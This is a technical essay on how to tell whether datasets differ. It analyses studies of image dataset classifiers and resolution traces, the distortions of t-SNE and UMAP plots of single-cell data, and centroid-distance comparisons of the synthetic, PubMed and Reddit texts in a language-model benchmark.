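Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that resizing doesn't remove this information. Enlarging a 100-pixel image to 224 pixels makes it smooth, because the added pixels are blends of their neighbours. Shrinking a 640-pixel image to the same size leaves sharper detail. A network can learn to recognise these traces, and the three collections differ in typical resolution.

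Saleknia and Sabokrou first trained three networks on 10,000 images from each collection. The networks had different designs, but all were 84% to 87% accurate and made similar mistakes. Most of the misclassified images had resolutions that were common in more than one collection.

They then generated textures that showed no objects or scenes, and gave them to the same networks. At 100 by 100 pixels, a resolution common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75–83% of 1,000 textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, which is typical of CC, they assigned only 23–26% to DataComp and 49–57% to CC. So changing the resolution can change the prediction when there is no recognisable content, though in real photographs content may outweigh this effect. The experiment doesn't measure accuracy, because the textures come from none of the collections.

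Saleknia and Sabokrou ran two further experiments in which they changed the real images. In the first, they shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224, to weaken the traces of its original size. In the second, they shrank each image to 224 pixels, restored it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other. They trained new networks on the resulting "residual images".

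| Network | Ordinary images | Resized in two steps | Residual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2% | 70.9% | 88.5% |
| MViTv2 | 86.5% | 68.4% | 89.4% |
| EfficientViT | 85.0% | 71.6% | 88.9% |

The drop of 13 to 18 points after two-step resizing fits their explanation, but shrinking an image also removes details of its content. Liu and He's network was still 78.4% accurate on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% accurate at 32 by 32, although it was trained on 100 times as much data. Such small images probably retain little trace of their original resolution.

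The residual images also contain some content, because subtracting a blurred copy leaves the edges of objects. They probably make the original resolution more obvious too, because an image smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing when it is enlarged and shrunk again, so its residual should be nearly blank. The high accuracy shows that resizing effects and fine detail together are enough to identify the source, but not how much each contributes.

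### Clustering without source labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content without training a classifier on the source labels. They use embeddings from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images to give similar vectors to different crops and recoloured versions of the same image. This training should make the embeddings less sensitive to resolution. They then reduce each embedding to 20 numbers with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar images close together.

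Next, k-means divides the images into three clusters. It repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its images. Finally, Saleknia and Sabokrou match the clusters to the collections in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

They also ran a control in which both sets of images had the same content. They enlarged DataComp images with a network that adds plausible detail, then tried to distinguish the enlarged images from the originals.

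| Method, all using DINOv2 | Three collections | Original or enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network's final stage | 85.7% | 95.4% |
| Linear classifier on fixed embeddings | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Clustering | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou describe the 47.0% as near chance and conclude that the collections differ much less in content than classifier results suggest. As a check, they used the same method on CIFAR-10, a set of images of ten kinds of object, and it put 81.8% of the images in the right cluster. A larger version of DINOv2 raised this to 96.4%, but the result for the web collections was still only 46.0%.

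However, 47.0% is about 50 standard deviations above chance, because the accuracy of random guessing on at least 30,000 images has a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points. Even the clustering shows that the collections differ.

A result at chance would not have proved the collections alike either, because k-means groups images by their largest differences, whether or not these relate to the source. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of animal and beach pictures. In a two-dimensional embedding, animals are at −10 and beaches at 10 on the first axis, while the first collection is at −1 and the second at 1 on the second axis. K-means minimises the average squared distance to the cluster centres, which is 1 if the images are split by subject and 100 if they are split by collection, so it separates animals from beaches. Each cluster then contains half of each collection,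 for an accuracy of 50%, although a classifier could identify the source perfectly from the second axis.

This happened with the enlarged images. A linear classifier distinguished them from the originals 76.6% of the time, so the embeddings contained a difference that clustering missed completely. Saleknia and Sabokrou see this as an advantage because the difference had nothing to do with content. But k-means can't distinguish differences in content from other differences, so it could miss a subtle difference in content too.

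CIFAR-10 is not a good test case for telling web image collections apart because k-means easily finds groups like its classes. Web collections are more likely to contain the same subjects in different proportions.

More clusters might reveal such differences, so Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between 2 and 10. They measured the match between clusters and collections by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 100 for identical ones. It was 6.6 with three clusters and 7.4 with ten, which they take as evidence that there were no finer differences to find. But NMI is

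NMI = 100 × 2I / (H₁ + H₂),

where I is the information that the clusters give about the source, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings. The entropy of the clusters rises with their number, so a constant NMI implies that I is rising. If the clusters are about equal in size, I grows from 0.10 bits with three clusters to 0.18 bits with ten. This is still only a small part of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the source every time, but ten clusters are also very few for collections this varied.

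### Evidence of different content

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested the role of content more directly by removing different kinds of information from images in the same three collections and training a new dataset classifier each time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
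| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Maps of which object or surface is where | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long descriptions in words | 66.1% |
| One-sentence descriptions in words | 63.8% |
| New images generated from the short descriptions | 58.1% |
| The average colour of each image | 48.5% |

Because the descriptions contain no pixels, they are strong evidence that the collections differ in content. However, a language model wrote them and may have described small images more vaguely, so resolution could still have had some influence. The generated images all came from one generator, so they carry no traces of how the original files were processed.

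Both research groups found similar themes in the collections. YFCC has many outdoor scenes, DataComp has many product pictures and graphics, and CC has more people and indoor scenes than DataComp. The classifiers therefore seem to use both content and resolution. The accuracies don't show how much each contributes, because the source of an image can be identifiable in several ways.

Classifiers can tell datasets apart even when their images have the same file format and size. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four datasets. They split the images by patient, saved them all with the same compression and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the corners where scanners often leave marks. The best classifier still had an average F1 score of 99.3% at identifying which dataset an image came from.

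The score was 88.6% with only the outlines of organs. These outlines contain no image texture, so differences in patients or in how they were positioned may explain the result. Or the network that drew the outlines may have made different mistakes on different datasets.

### When traces affect a benchmark score

Traces of how an image was processed can change a model's score on an unrelated task. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined the embeddings of 47 image networks. A linear classifier using embeddings from some networks trained on captioned images could predict with over 80% accuracy how much an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. Changing how images were processed also changed how well the embeddings worked for recognising objects.

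In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how networks come to rely on such traces. They assigned a compression setting to each class in ImageNet and varied how often images of that class used it. As the link between class and setting became stronger, a network trained on these images became more accurate on test images with the same link. Its accuracy on the original test images stayed about the same while the link was weak and fell once it was strong. A benchmark with the same link would therefore overstate how well the network recognises objects elsewhere.

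In some benchmarks, such traces are enough to produce a high score. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a network received only a 20-by-20-pixel patch of blank background from each photo in a face recognition dataset. The network identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing.

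Whether a trace affects a comparison depends on the models as well as the data. Stojnić and colleagues found that training with blurred, recoloured and greyscale images made a network much less sensitive to processing, and DINOv2 was trained in this way. If two datasets differ only in compression, such a network might score almost the same on both, while a network that relies on compression might score higher on one of them. Resolution can also affect scores when a network uses no shortcut, because small objects are harder to recognise in low-resolution images.

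### Comparing scores after the test

If a dataset classifier does much better than chance, the two datasets differ, and the same model may score differently on them. For example, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 as a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Liu and He still trained a classifier that told the two apart with 81.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

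Recht and colleagues found that models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new images. PNASNet's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and ResNet-152's fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Comparing PNASNet's new score with ResNet-152's original score would put ResNet-152 ahead by 6.1 points, even though PNASNet was more accurate on both test sets. The order of the models hardly changed between the test sets, so when two datasets fail a comparability test, scores can't be compared across them, but the datasets may still rank models similarly.

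The classifier's accuracy also doesn't predict how much scores will change. An accuracy of 81.8% means that d is at least 0.64, which would allow a difference of at least 64 points, far more than the actual difference. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) report four datasets for which statistical tests clearly detected a shift but the model's accuracy did not fall by a harmful amount. To help judge whether a detected difference is harmful, *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests labelling the new examples that a dataset classifier ranks as most unusual, then measuring the model's accuracy on them.

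A difference in class balance alone can make two datasets fail the test. If 17% of one dataset and 50% of another are positive, a classifier that recognises only the class can identify the source 66.5% of the time. Running the test separately within each class removes this effect. Torralba and Efros did this in part by comparing only cars.

Near-chance accuracy at telling two datasets apart supports comparing scores across them if the classifier was flexible, had enough training data and was tested on enough examples. Even then, small differences between the datasets can matter when two models have similar scores. If the classifier is 55% accurate, a model's score could still differ by ten points between the datasets, or by more if a better classifier exists.

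The test also cannot reveal differences in labelling rules if the classifier receives only the inputs. If both datasets use the same set of labels, also giving the classifier each example's label would let it detect such differences.

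## What t-SNE and UMAP plots of single-cell data can and cannot show

A dataset classifier summarises the difference between two datasets as an accuracy. Many researchers plot the data instead. They compute an embedding for every example, project all the embeddings together onto two dimensions, usually with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, and colour each point by its dataset. They treat the datasets as comparable if the colours overlap, but not if they form separate clusters.

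The practice is especially common and disputed in single-cell biology. A single-cell dataset describes each cell by thousands of measurements of gene activity. Biologists often merge cells from several experiments and plot them to check whether they mix. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the standard workflow as PCA, then a graph linking each cell to its nearest neighbours, then clustering and a UMAP plot. The gene measurements take the place of embeddings, but the projection methods work the same way on both.

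### How the three methods work

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. A PCA plot shows each example's position along the first two directions. This projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so points far apart on the plot are far apart in the original space, but points that overlap may still differ in other directions. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) includes examples in which the first two directions held 49% of the variance for one set of mouse brain cells but under 7% for embeddings of Wikipedia paragraphs. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) used generated data with ten well-separated groups whose centres were all equally far apart, and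 the groups overlapped heavily on a PCA plot. Ten such centres spread equally over nine dimensions, so two directions can hold only two ninths of the variance between the centres.

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together instead of preserving all distances. It starts by converting the distances from each point i into probabilities,

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original space, and the sum runs over every point except i. Close points get high probabilities and distant points get probabilities near zero.

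The width σᵢ determines how far point i's neighbourhood reaches. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and t-SNE sets each σᵢ so that the entropy of point i's probabilities equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, the probabilities have the same entropy as an even choice among 30 neighbours. Points in sparse regions therefore get wider neighbourhoods. t-SNE then combines the two probabilities for each pair into one similarity, Pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n, where n is the number of points.

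On the plot, the similarity of two points is

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + rₖₗ²)⁻¹,

where rᵢⱼ is their distance on the plot and the sum runs over all pairs. This function falls more slowly with distance than the exponential does, so moderately distant points can spread out and leave room for the others. Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities,

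KL = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ).

Close neighbours in the data have a large P, so plotting them far apart, where Q is small, adds a lot to the divergence. Plotting two unrelated points close together adds much less. The divergence has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different plots.

UMAP also starts from neighbours, linking each point to its nearest ones (15 by default) in a weighted graph. It then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen points apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger attraction, which makes its clusters tighter. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain in *ibUMAP* that UMAP also applies each push immediately, so early random choices affect all later moves.

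### Adding a constant to every squared distance

A t-SNE plot with two separate islands doesn't show how far apart the two groups are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, base their proof of this on a simple property: adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged. Each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

exp[−(d² + C) / 2σ²] = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

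The factor exp(−C / 2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities stay the same. The widths that match the perplexity therefore stay the same, and so does the set of plots that t-SNE can produce.

Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two cells in the same group and 9 between cells in different groups, so cells in different groups are three times as far apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 109, or distances of 10.05 and 10.44, and the ratio drops from 3 to about 1.04. With σ = 1, a cell from the same group is still e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely to count as a neighbour as a cell from the other group, so the plot shows the same two clusters.

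The silhouette score measures this loss of separation. For each point, it computes (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and 0 means minimal separation. In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset with a positive silhouette score can be changed to bring its score arbitrarily close to 0 without changing its possible t-SNE plots.

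They built such an impostor for PBMC3k, a well-known dataset of 2,638 blood cells, from a version with 50 numbers per cell. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed a set of points with the new distances. The impostor's cells are all nearly the same distance apart, but its t-SNE plot is hard to distinguish from the original's.

The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. A classifier that labels cells by their nearest neighbours would do equally well on both versions. The groups on the impostor's plot are real in this sense, and the plot is misleading only about the size of the gap between them. If two datasets appear as separate clusters, the difference between them may be large or tiny compared with the variation within each.

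Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can still find groups that the noise nearly hides. Biologists usually reduce the data with PCA first. Bergam and colleagues found that the invariance is then no longer exact, but datasets with very different separation still gave similar plots. In UMAP plots, the impostor's clusters looked much like the original's but changed position.

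### Central points and outliers

Adding a single point to a dataset can hide two groups in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed them as two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

With so many dimensions, nearly every point is closer to the mean than to any other point, because every other point has its own random deviations and the mean has almost none. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most points, received a large share of their neighbour probability and drew them together on the plot. Bergam and colleagues chose its position to do the most damage, so ordinary data may rarely contain such a point. One added point affected UMAP less, but several could change its clusters considerably.

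t-SNE tends to draw outliers close to the other points even when they are very different. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however distant its neighbours are, so even an extreme outlier is pulled towards other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large dataset, one point can be at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest of the plot away from it (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is less than 1). In practice, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times the diameter.

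They also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. A t-SNE plot could similarly make two datasets seem to overlap completely even if one contains some examples unlike any in the other.

### Plots that reverse the mixing of two datasets

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) tested whether plots show how well two sets of cells mix. For each cell, they calculated the share of its nearest neighbours that came from the same set, first in the merged gene data and then on the UMAP plot. One comparison used cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, processed in two ways. Another used pancreas cells measured with two techniques and merged by two programs, MNN and Scanorama.

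| Merged data | Mixing in the gene data | Mixing on the UMAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo cells, log-normalised | Mostly mixed | Less mixed |
| Embryo cells, rescaled after merging | Some populations completely separate | Well mixed |
| Pancreas cells, merged by MNN | Similar to Scanorama | Well mixed |
| Pancreas cells, merged by Scanorama | Similar to MNN | Separate |

The two programs merged the pancreas cells about equally well, but their plots make MNN look much better. The embryo plots were wrong in both directions, so neither overlap nor separation on a plot reliably shows whether two datasets mix.

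t-SNE and UMAP plots lose most of each cell's nearest neighbours. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest on the plots. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of all cells in the two lists that appear in both, was above 0.7, so on average fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same.

t-SNE and UMAP plots also distort the distances between cells. Chari and Pachter found millions of small groups in which the cells were all about equally far apart. On a flat plot, at most three points can be equally far apart, so larger groups have to be distorted. In the plots, the ratio of the largest distance in a group to the smallest rose by a factor of 4 to 200.

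### The case for the plots

Chari and Pachter called t-SNE and UMAP plots counterproductive for exploring single-cell data. To illustrate how arbitrary the plots can be, they trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected to the measures, because biologists mostly use the plots to find groups of similar cells. When they classified each cell by its ten nearest neighbours on the plot, they got the right cell type more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP kept under 40% of the exact neighbours, but the new neighbours were usually cells of the same type. The type labels came from clustering,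 which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

The reply is convincing about cell types, but it is deliberately limited to the elephant argument and does not cover the mixing results. Two datasets can differ within each cell type, and a plot that replaces one neighbour with another of the same type can easily change how mixed the datasets look. Lause and colleagues also agree that the plots distort distances and that researchers should check anything they find in a plot against the original data.

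Bergam and colleagues cite proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora and colleagues that t-SNE shows separate clusters if the data consist of roughly spherical groups that are far enough apart. Two datasets that formed such groups would appear as separate clusters, so complete overlap is evidence against a difference that large. It isn't evidence against smaller differences, and real data often don't meet the proofs' conditions. Coda and colleagues note that t-SNE can also form false clusters when the data are only weakly clustered, so separate clusters on a plot don't imply well-separated groups in the data.

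Plots are most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. De Bodt and colleagues list cases where plots revealed duplicated samples, wrong labels and differences between batches of measurements. In a collection of research abstracts, a plot revealed clusters of retracted papers. An oddly elongated shape can mean that someone left the sample number in the data as if it were a measurement. These findings are easy to confirm by looking at the examples themselves, so it doesn't matter much that the plot distorts distances.

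### How much UMAP plots vary between runs

Chen and colleagues ran UMAP five times on the same 56,962 cells without fixing the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. They ran the same clustering program on each result and found between 37 and 45 clusters. Typically, about 21% of the cells changed cluster between two runs. The overall layouts were similar, with a correlation of 0.94 between the distances in one run and those in another. Across 66 datasets, a point typically kept about 69% of its 15 nearest neighbours on the plot from one run to the next.

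Results on text data can vary in the same way. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI software that drafts medical notes, used UMAP to group its findings about errors. Runs with three random seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters. The average agreement between the groupings was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Across 24 combinations of UMAP and clustering settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54. This variation also matters for methods that use UMAP before clustering, as Saleknia and Sabokrou did with web images.

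Other data give stable results. *Exploiting correlations in multi-coincidence Coulomb explosion patterns for differentiating molecular structures* (2025) reports a silhouette score of 0.84 on UMAP plots of molecular fragments, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over 100 seeds.

Fixing the seed makes a plot repeatable, but it only reproduces one of the possible layouts. Even agreement between many seeds doesn't show that a pattern is real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes 1,000 UMAP runs on the same random sample from a three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters. The plots were almost identical, and all of them had dense and sparse patches that the distribution lacks, because UMAP had fitted the chance irregularities of that sample.

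Changing the data slightly between runs, by adding noise or leaving out some points, can expose such patterns. In the same study, adding 1% or 5% noise and taking each point's median position reduced the false structure without greatly affecting the average quality of the plots.

### How to read a plot of two datasets

To compare two datasets on a t-SNE or UMAP plot, researchers should process them in the same way and project them together. Separate plots have unrelated coordinates, so groups in the same position on each need not correspond. Placing new data on an existing UMAP plot can also mislead. When Chari and Pachter did this with uniformly random points, the points took on a structure like that of the original cells. Sampling equal numbers from each dataset and drawing the points in random order prevents the larger dataset from covering the smaller one.

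It also helps to try several seeds, several perplexities or numbers of neighbours, and more than one method. Chari and Pachter compared UMAP plots made with 5 and 50 neighbours, and some cell populations that seemed to exist in only one group of embryos disappeared when the setting changed. De Bodt and colleagues plotted genetic data from 3,450 people in 26 populations and found separate clusters with t-SNE and UMAP, but more continuous variation with PCA. They warn that t-SNE and UMAP may place a child with parents from different continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. A PCA plot can show that such clusters are parts of a continuum.

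Colouring the points by class as well as by dataset helps to distinguish different kinds of mismatch. Suppose that 80% of one dataset and 20% of another are pictures of cats, and the rest are pictures of dogs. A plot coloured by dataset would show one island mostly from the first dataset and another mostly from the second, as if their content differed. Colouring by class would show that the islands are cats and dogs, so the datasets may differ only in class balance. If points from both datasets fall in the same region but are labelled differently in each, the datasets may follow different labelling rules. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend colouring by details such as where and when each sample was collected, which can reveal technical differences between batches.

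Any pattern found on a plot needs to be checked in the original space. To check whether two datasets mix, one can use the full embeddings to calculate the share of each example's nearest neighbours that come from its own dataset, as Chari and Pachter did. With 1,000 examples from each dataset, perfect mixing would give an average of about 50%. With 9,000 and 1,000, it would give about 90% for the larger dataset and 10% for the smaller, so a high share can reflect unequal sizes rather than separation. Repeating the calculation within each class removes the effect of class balance.

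In the original space, noise in many dimensions can make all distances similar. Lause and colleagues found that neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP plots predicted cell type at least as well as neighbours in the full gene data. Near-perfect mixing among nearest neighbours in the original space could therefore hide a difference that affects only a few dimensions. A dataset classifier trained on the full embeddings is a useful second check because it can learn which dimensions matter.

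## Centroid distances between three text sources in one benchmark

To compare datasets with a number instead of a plot, researchers often average each dataset's embeddings to get its centroid, then measure the distance between centroids. Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CondRelBench*, used centroids and several statistical tests to compare three sources of text in a new benchmark. Their conclusion that the sources differ is well supported, but most of their checks measured how varied each source is rather than how far apart the sources are.

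### Three sources, three rankings

CondRelBench tests whether language models keep track of the conditions attached to a claim. For example, a study may find that having two or more children lowers the risk of breast cancer, but only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. In one task, a model reads a text and extracts such claims in four parts: the two related things, the relation and the condition.

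The texts are 3,000 synthetic paragraphs, 681 paragraphs from 200 PubMed papers on prostate cancer genomics, and 695 Reddit posts from four forums. The next table shows recall for five models without fine-tuning, with ranks in brackets. Recall is the share of annotated claims for which a model found all four parts.

| Model | Synthetic | PubMed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 87.1% (1) | 23.3% (2) | 2.9% (3) |
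| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% (2) | 4.6% (5) | 0.6% (5) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.9% (3) | 22.6% (3) | 3.5% (2) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.5% (4) | 24.9% (1) | 6.7% (1) |
| Phi-4-mini | 70.4% (5) | 6.4% (4) | 1.2% (4) |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest recall on PubMed and Reddit but is fourth of five on the synthetic text. Qwen is second on the synthetic text and last on the other two. The top three models on PubMed are within about two points of each other, so their order may be due to chance. Qwen's drop is far too large to be due to chance.

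GPT-5.4-mini ranks low on synthetic text mostly because it matched the annotated relation in the claims only 74% of the time, compared with 92% for Kimi-K2. It may word relations differently from the annotators. It found the other parts of the claims, the two related things and the condition, about as often as Kimi-K2 did.

The labels also differ in quality. Two people independently annotated a sample of the texts, and their agreement on whole claims, measured by F1, was 0.92 for PubMed and 0.66 for Reddit. Some of the low recall on Reddit may therefore reflect uncertain labels.

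In a second task, models decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or gives too little evidence. Nearly every claim in the benchmark has five statements with fixed labels, so about 20% of the statements are supported in each source. Class balance therefore can't explain differences between the sources on this task. After fine-tuning on the synthetic part, SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, had an average F1 score of 0.99 on synthetic text, 0.93 on PubMed and 0.59 on Reddit.

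### Distance to a source's own centroid

Anuyah and colleagues computed an embedding of each text with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public model that turns a text into 384 numbers. The sources occupied different regions of a PCA plot. For a numerical check, they then measured the cosine distance between each text and the centroid of its own source. The cosine distance between vectors a and b is

1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

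which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Source | Mean distance to own centroid | Average similarity of two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.287 | 0.51 |
| PubMed | 0.363 | 0.41 |
| Reddit | 0.476 | 0.27 |

The last column is calculated from the distances. According to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, the model's embeddings all have length 1. The average cosine similarity to the centroid therefore equals the centroid's length, and the mean distance is 1 minus that length. The square of the length is the average cosine similarity between two texts from the source, so a longer centroid means the texts are more alike.

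The synthetic texts are the most alike and the Reddit posts the least. Anuyah and colleagues attribute this difference to Reddit's informality, but the range of topics may matter as much. The PubMed papers are all about prostate cancer genomics, while the four Reddit forums cover debates, relationships, simple explanations and prostate cancer. Calculating the distance separately for each forum would show how much of the variety among Reddit posts comes from mixing topics.

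Anuyah and colleagues also suggest that Reddit's variety helps explain why models do worst on it. The sources rank in the same order by variety and by difficulty, but with only three sources, that would happen by chance one time in six.

They used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the differences in distance could be due to chance. The test ranks all N distances together, from smallest to largest, and calculates

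H = 12 / [N(N + 1)] × Σ nₛ (Rₛ − (N + 1)/2)²,

where nₛ is the number of texts in source s and Rₛ is their average rank. If the three sources had the same distribution of distances, each average rank would be close to (N + 1)/2 and H would be small. With three groups, the probability of a value of at least H by chance is approximately e^(−H/2). The result was H = 285.51, which gives a p-value of 10⁻⁶². Tests of each pair of sources were also significant.

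Such a small p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. The source explains H/(N − 1) of the variance in ranks, where N is the number of texts in the test. For the same H and p-value, this share is 6.5% if the test included all 4,376 texts and 48% if it included a sample of 600.

These tests compare how widely each source is spread around its own centroid, not how far apart the centroids are. Calculated from the mean distances, the PubMed centroid has a length of 0.637 and the Reddit centroid a length of 0.524. The straight-line distance between them would be 0.11 if they pointed in the same direction and 0.82 if they were at right angles, and the published distances would be the same in both cases.

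### Distance between two centroids

Measuring separation requires the distance between the centroids themselves. For datasets A and B with embeddings xᵢ and yⱼ,

c_A = (1/n_A) × Σ xᵢ and c_B = (1/n_B) × Σ yⱼ.

The Euclidean centroid distance is ‖c_A − c_B‖, and the cosine centroid distance is 1 − c_A·c_B / (‖c_A‖ ‖c_B‖).

For individual embeddings of length 1, it hardly matters whether we use Euclidean or cosine distance. The squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same nearest neighbours, as Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) point out in *VIBE*. This relation need not hold for centroids, because a centroid is shorter than the embeddings it averages unless they are all identical. If the PubMed and Reddit centroids pointed in the same direction, their cosine distance would be 0, but their Euclidean distance would be 0.11.

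Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine distance of 0.005, while the Euclidean distance remains 1.41. If all of a model's embeddings share a large component, the cosine distances between centroids will be close to zero even for very different datasets.

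### How class balance moves a centroid

The centroid of a dataset with two classes is a weighted average of the class centroids,

c = π μ₊ + (1 − π) μ₋,

where π is the prevalence of the positive class. Suppose that two datasets have identical class centroids but different prevalences. Subtracting one centroid from the other gives

‖c_A − c_B‖ = |π_A − π_B| × ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

If two datasets have the same distribution of examples within each class, but 50% of one and 5% of the other are positive, their centroids will still differ. With class centroids 2 apart, the datasets' centroids are 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 apart.

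A difference in class balance can also hide a difference in content. If dataset A's negative and positive centroids are at 0 and 2 on a line and its prevalence is 50%, its overall centroid is at 1. If dataset B's class centroids are both 0.9 higher and its prevalence is 5%, its overall centroid is also at 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1.

Calculating the distance separately for each class solves both problems. In the first example, the distance is 0 for each class, and in the second it is 0.9 for each.

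The same applies to topics and other subgroups. Reddit's centroid, for example, depends on how many posts come from each forum. Comparing only the prostate cancer posts with the PubMed paragraphs would keep the topic roughly constant, so the remaining distance would mostly reflect style and purpose.

### Different datasets with the same centroid

Two datasets can have the same centroid and still be very different. If one dataset's points are split evenly between −1 and 1, and another's between −10 and 10, both centroids are at 0.

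If all embeddings have length 1, two datasets with the same centroid also have the same average squared distance from it, but their examples can still lie in different places. Suppose dataset A has equal numbers of examples at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and dataset B has equal numbers at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). All these vectors have length 1, and both centroids are at (0, 0, 0.8), so the centroid distance is 0. Yet the two datasets have no embeddings in common, and a flexible classifier could identify the source of every example.

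### How far apart chance puts two centroids

The centroids of two samples from the same distribution rarely coincide, and in many dimensions they can be far apart. Suppose each sample has 200 examples with 768 independent dimensions, each with variance 1. In each dimension, the average of 200 examples has a variance of 1/200, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/200 = 0.01. Summing over the 768 dimensions gives an expected squared distance of 7.68, or a distance of about 2.8.

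The distance is between 2.6 and 2.9 for about 95% of sample pairs. A researcher who expected identical distributions to give a distance near zero would therefore almost always conclude that the datasets differ.

Larger samples reduce the noise. With 5,000 examples in each sample, chance gives a distance of about 0.55. Per-class centroids are noisier because each class has fewer examples. If two datasets of 200 examples each have 100 and 10 positives, the centroids of the positives are typically 9.2 apart by chance.

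A real difference adds to the squared distance. With 200 examples in each dataset, a true distance of 1 raises the expected squared distance from 7.68 to 8.68, so the measured distance is about 2.9 instead of 2.8. Subtracting V_A/n_A + V_B/n_B from the squared distance corrects for sampling noise, where V is the sum of a dataset's variances over all dimensions and n is its number of examples.

For embeddings of length 1, V is 1 minus the squared length of the centroid, or 0.59 for PubMed and 0.73 for Reddit. With 681 paragraphs and 695 posts, chance alone would put the centroids about 0.04 apart. Counting each of the 200 papers as one example, because paragraphs from the same paper are related, raises this to 0.06. The centroids are at least 0.11 apart, the difference between their lengths, so they differ by more than chance would explain. Anuyah and colleagues didn't report the actual distance.

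### Reference distances

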